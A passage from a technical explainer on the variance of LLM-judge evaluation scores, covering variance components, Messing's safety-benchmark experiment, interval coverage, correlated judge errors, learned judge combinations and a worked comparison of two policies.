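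Software such as the R package lme4 estimates the variance of each term. If every specification scores every item once, the evaluator can also estimate the specification variance by hand:

$$\hat\tau^2=s_{\text{avg}}^2-\frac{\text{MS}_{\text{res}}}{N}$$

$s_{\text{avg}}^2$ is the variance of the specifications' average scores, and $\text{MS}_{\text{res}}$ is the variance left in single scores after removing the item and specification averages. Suppose three specifications average 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66 on 100 items, and $\text{MS}_{\text{res}}$ is 0.06. The averages have a variance of 0.0009, but 0.06/100 = 0.0006 of that is noise, so $\hat\tau$ is about 0.017 rather than 0.03. The estimate of a small component is often exactly zero, and the evaluator should report the zero rather than drop the term.

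For a new design with $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ calls, the projected variance of the average is

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma_\lambda^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{\phi\lambda}^2}{VM}\Big)+\frac1N\Big(\sigma_\alpha^2+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{VM}+\frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{VMR}\Big)$$

More items reduce only the second bracket, and more calls reduce only its last term.

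The model has no term for a judge that favours one policy over another, which Messing lists as a limitation. To compare policies A and B, the evaluator can subtract A's score from B's on each request and fit the same model to the differences. Then $\lambda_m$ is how much judge $m$ favours B, so its standard deviation across judges is their contribution to $\tau_D$.

### Messing's safety experiment

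Messing applied the method to AILuminate, the safety benchmark. Four models each answered 36 prompts, and he removed three refusals, leaving 141 responses. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response was safe, eight times for each combination of five wordings and three temperatures. The judges made 50,760 calls in total and rated 94 percent of the responses safe.

The appendix gives shares of the variance in single verdicts, and the main text gives shares of the variance in the average.

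| Source | Single verdicts | Average over 141 items |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 44% | 16.7% |
| Differences between items in a hazard category | 18% | 20.8% |
| Repeated calls and unexplained variation | 28% | under 1% |
| Item-by-wording | 4% | under 5% |
| Wording-by-judge | at most 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Judges' overall leniency | left out | 43.8% |

Judges disagreed mostly about particular responses, and wording mattered much less. Most of that disagreement averages out over 141 items, but the error from differences in overall leniency shrinks only as more judges are added.

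The paper's two projection formulas lead to different advice. The appendix's formula leaves out the judges' overall leniency. It gives a safe rate of 0.942 ± 0.028 and predicts that doubling the items would cut the variance by 38.7 percent. The main text's formula, shown above, includes leniency by adding $\sigma_\lambda^2/M$. Given the published shares, that term would widen the interval to about ± 0.037, and doubling the items would cut the variance by only about a fifth. The main text's formula suits a team that wants to generalize to other judges, whereas the appendix's is enough for one that will keep these three.

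Messing also projected the precision of 360 designs. Three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight calls each would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. The published shares imply that using nine times as many items, still with one judge and one wording, would cut the standard error by only about a tenth.

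### How well the intervals performed

To check coverage, Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature as a separate study and counted how often a combination's interval contained the average over all 45. Because MMLU has no judge, the three models being tested took the judges' place, and the target was each model's own average.

| Task | How far the usual standard error fell short | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
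|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdicts | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political ideology, rated 1 to 5 | 41% | 49% | 93% |
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |

The main text puts the shortfall for safety and ideology higher, at 53 to 70 percent.

Of the 45 combinations, 80 percent is 36 and 49 percent is 22. The combinations share the same items, so they aren't 45 independent studies. The target is the average over these same combinations, so the check doesn't show how the intervals would perform with new judges.

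Messing left out a version of the ideology task in which judges compared two responses. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku picked response A in 5 to 15 percent of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22 to 34 percent and Gemini in 55 to 71 percent. Even the corrected interval covered the overall average only 31 percent of the time. Judges still picked the second response 66 percent of the time after he balanced the order, so position preference may explain part of the gap. A wider interval around an average of incompatible answers is not much use, so the evaluator should fix the comparison first.

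This result does not necessarily conflict with *Ask Which, Not How Good*, where comparisons nearly removed the policy-by-specification interaction. That study averaged both orders and measured whether judges favour different systems. Messing measured disagreement about items and overall rates, and judges can disagree about both while still ranking the systems alike.

A larger test used 4,676 battles from Chatbot Arena, with three judges and five wordings. The usual interval had reasonable coverage with 100 battles but only 78 percent coverage with 2,000, while the corrected interval's coverage stayed at or above 95 percent. The corrected interval was too wide for its target, the average over the study's 15 combinations of judge and wording, because it also allowed for new judges and wordings.

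### Why the shares change

The 44 percent share for item-by-judge disagreement can change even when the three judges stay the same. Messing later had these judges and two other groups of three score 24 of the AILuminate items, and the share for the original group fell to 23.8 percent.

| Judges | Item-by-judge disagreement | Differences between items in a category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.8% | 49.8% |
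| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 17.2% |
| Three open-weight models | 28.3% | 46.9% |

Messing doesn't explain the drop, but the choice of items probably contributed. When 94 percent of verdicts are "safe", a random set of 24 items contains only one or two that are clearly unsafe or disputed, so a few items can change every share.

The base rate matters because each source's share of the variance depends on the size of the other sources. Suppose three judges disagree about 6 of 100 replies, and each judge is the only one to reject two of them. If all three pass the other 94, item-by-judge disagreement makes up all of the estimated variance. If they all reject ten of those 94, its share falls to about 19 percent, although they still disagree about the same six replies. In Messing's check, the share from disagreement also fell as the share from differences between items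 rose.

The share also depends on the statistical scale. When Messing refitted the full safety data on the log-odds scale, where a change from 98 to 99 percent is much larger than a change from 50 to 51 percent, the share due to item-by-judge disagreement rose from 44 to 87 percent.

The table shows that disagreement is a larger share of total variance for frontier judges than for weaker ones. Messing concludes from the 24-item check that frontier judges disagree more, but the larger share alone does not establish this. Evaluators should therefore publish the standard deviations in score points as well as the percentages.

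Components from one set of models may not suit another. In a simulation, projections transferred from a noisy, cheaper model to a stable one were off by 127 to 154 percent, but they still identified the most useful design change in about nine cases out of ten.

### How much three specifications can show

The number of specifications becomes a problem when the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the list. With $K$ specifications whose averages have a standard deviation $s$, and enough items to make sampling error negligible, the interval is

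$$\bar V\pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K}$$

The multiplier $t_{K-1}$ replaces 1.96 because $s$ is itself an estimate. The table assumes normal effects and $s=0.03$.

| Specifications | $t$ multiplier | 95% interval | Coverage with 1.96 instead | Plausible range for $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 0.075 | 81% | 0.016 to 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 0.037 | 88% | 0.018 to 0.086 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.021 | 92% | 0.021 to 0.055 |
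| 30 | 2.05 | ± 0.011 | 94% | 0.024 to 0.040 |

With three specifications, the data fit both a judge effect that hardly matters and one larger than most differences between policies.

Messing uses a multiplier of 1.96 for all his intervals. He also divides the squared differences in leniency by the number of judges $M$ instead of $M-1$. This is correct for describing a fixed panel, but when generalizing to new judges from a panel of three, it makes the variance a third too small on average. In one of his simulations, with 30 items, three wordings and three judges, coverage was 89 to 91 percent instead of 95. He attributes the shortfall to the small design.

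Evaluators need enough levels of each factor to estimate its effect. Three judges with ten wordings each make 30 specifications, but the evaluator still has only three judges from which to estimate how judges differ. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used 48 prompts on 40 items, which is plenty for studying wording, but only two judge models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treated raters as a random sample and had seven AI raters but only two human raters. The standard error multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.45 with seven raters and would be 12.7 with two.

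A small pilot is still useful for choosing a design. Messing compared a 4,050-call subset of the ideology data, which cost $16, with the full 54,000 calls, which cost $75. The main sources of variance ranked in the same order in both. The variance projected from the subset was within 6 percent of the full result for comparisons but 25.5 percent too low for ratings. A separate pilot could do worse, because this subset was drawn from the same data it was compared with.

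### What averaging over judges removes

Averaging over judges reduces the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. If each judge's average has an error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation $r$, the variance of the error in the average over $M$ judges is

$$\sigma_e^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

As $M$ grows, this approaches $r\sigma_e^2$ instead of zero. The table uses $\sigma_e=0.05$.

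| Correlation | Error, 1 judge | Error, 3 judges | Error, 10 judges | Typical spread between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

The judges in the bottom row agree with each other most, but their average is the least accurate. The spread between them reflects only the error they don't share, so the evaluator needs human labels to find the error they do share.

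Han and Kim found that real judges share errors, even across providers. Judges from the same family are even more alike. *Ask Which, Not How Good* tested five open-weight judges and found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. However, mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed.

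Averaging over judges and wordings can still bring LLM verdicts closer to human ones. In Messing's Arena test, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human voter from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when judges rated responses, and from 68.3 to 69.6 percent when they compared them. In a smaller test on 50 responses about state institutions, it raised accuracy from 76.3 to 80.2 percent, measured against nine human raters. The LLM verdicts were always right on the third of responses where they varied least, but only 54.6 percent of the time on the third where they varied most. Disagreement between judges can therefore show which responses people should check.

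A majority vote of several judge calls can make a shared error worse. If nine independent calls each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time. The variance of a single verdict is 0.24 in both cases. As *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* points out, variance components don't show whether the calls lean toward the correct answer.

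An evaluator can learn from labels how to combine judges' scores, instead of averaging them equally. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* with ten judges, each with its own rubric, on 2,000 responses. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the preference labels that each method explained.

| Method | $R^2$ |
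|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Fitted linear rule | 0.544 |
| Additive model (a separate curve for each judge) | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

A linear rule achieved more than half of the improvement over the plain average. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them harsher or more generous, the plain average lost up to 40 percent of its $R^2$, while the learned methods stayed fairly stable.

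But the preference labels came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a student or a chief executive, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned methods match people better. The ten judges also scored different qualities, so part of the benefit came from covering more of what the characters cared about, not from cancelling errors. A learned rule also reproduces errors in its labels. When half of the simulated raters compressed their scores toward the middle of the scale, $R^2$ fell below 0.40.

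### A worked report for policies A and B

Suppose the shop revises both policies and compares them again on 1,000 requests. It settles on three judges (P, Q and R) and three wordings of one instruction, with P and wording 1 as the main specification. The invented results below show B's lead over A.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
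| Judge Q | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| Judge R | −0.004 | −0.012 | 0.001 | −0.005 |

The shop could publish the table with this summary:

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Values under the main specification | A 0.61, B 0.66, each ± 0.025 |
| B's lead under the main specification | 0.050 ± 0.025 (item sampling only) |
| B's mean lead over the nine specifications | 0.025 ± 0.019 (item sampling only) |
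| Spread of the lead across specifications | standard deviation 0.025, range −0.012 to 0.056 |
| Specifications in which B leads | 7 of 9 (P 3 of 3, Q 3 of 3, R 1 of 3) |
| Unreadable replies | 0.1 to 0.8 percent per specification, left out of the averages |
| Judge versions | dated snapshot, provider and dates of the calls for P, Q and R |
| Prompts and settings | full text of the rubric and all three wordings, scale, temperature 0, one call per item, parser code |
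| Stored data | requests, responses and every score |

B looks clearly better under the main specification alone. The full table supports a weaker claim, that B scores higher with judges P and Q but there is no clear difference with R. The shop should break down the count of seven out of nine by judge, because the three wordings for the same judge give similar results.

If the shop wanted to generalize to other judges, it would have only the three judge averages to go on. Their standard deviation is 0.028, so the interval for the mean lead would be 0.025 ± 0.07, even before including the uncertainty from item sampling. Having staff label a random sample of both policies' replies would be a better way to find out which policy solves more problems.

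Published papers often omit the details in the lower half of the summary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* audited papers and found that, among those that compared systems by judge scores, 70 percent gave the number of items, 39 percent gave an exact judge version and 16 percent controlled the order of the responses.

The nine specifications take 18,000 judge calls, compared with 2,000 for the main one. If the shop used all 18,000 calls on the main specification, it could score 9,000 requests and narrow the interval for B's lead to ± 0.008. But it would have to run both policies on 8,000 more requests, and it would not learn that judge R scores the two policies about the same.

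A pilot can reduce the number of calls the broader test needs. In this example, the average lead varies about four times as much across judges as across wordings. Once the shop has learned this from a pilot, it can use all three judges with one wording on the 1,000 requests, which takes 6,000 calls.

However, adding judges doesn't always reduce the number of judge calls needed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated how many judges or items MT-Bench would need to reach a given reliability, which is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between the systems.

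| Target reliability | Judges needed with 30 items | Items needed with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 77 |
| 0.78 | 3 | 209 |
| 0.80 | 3 | no number is enough |

The judge count for the 0.80 target assumes three calls per item. If the other rows assume the same, reaching 0.75 would take 180 calls with two judges, or 77 with one judge and more items. These figures also depend on which judges are in the panel. Under the paper's generic rubric, MT-Bench would need 5 judges to reach 0.80 if they resembled the six current judges, but 25 if they resembled the full panel of nine.
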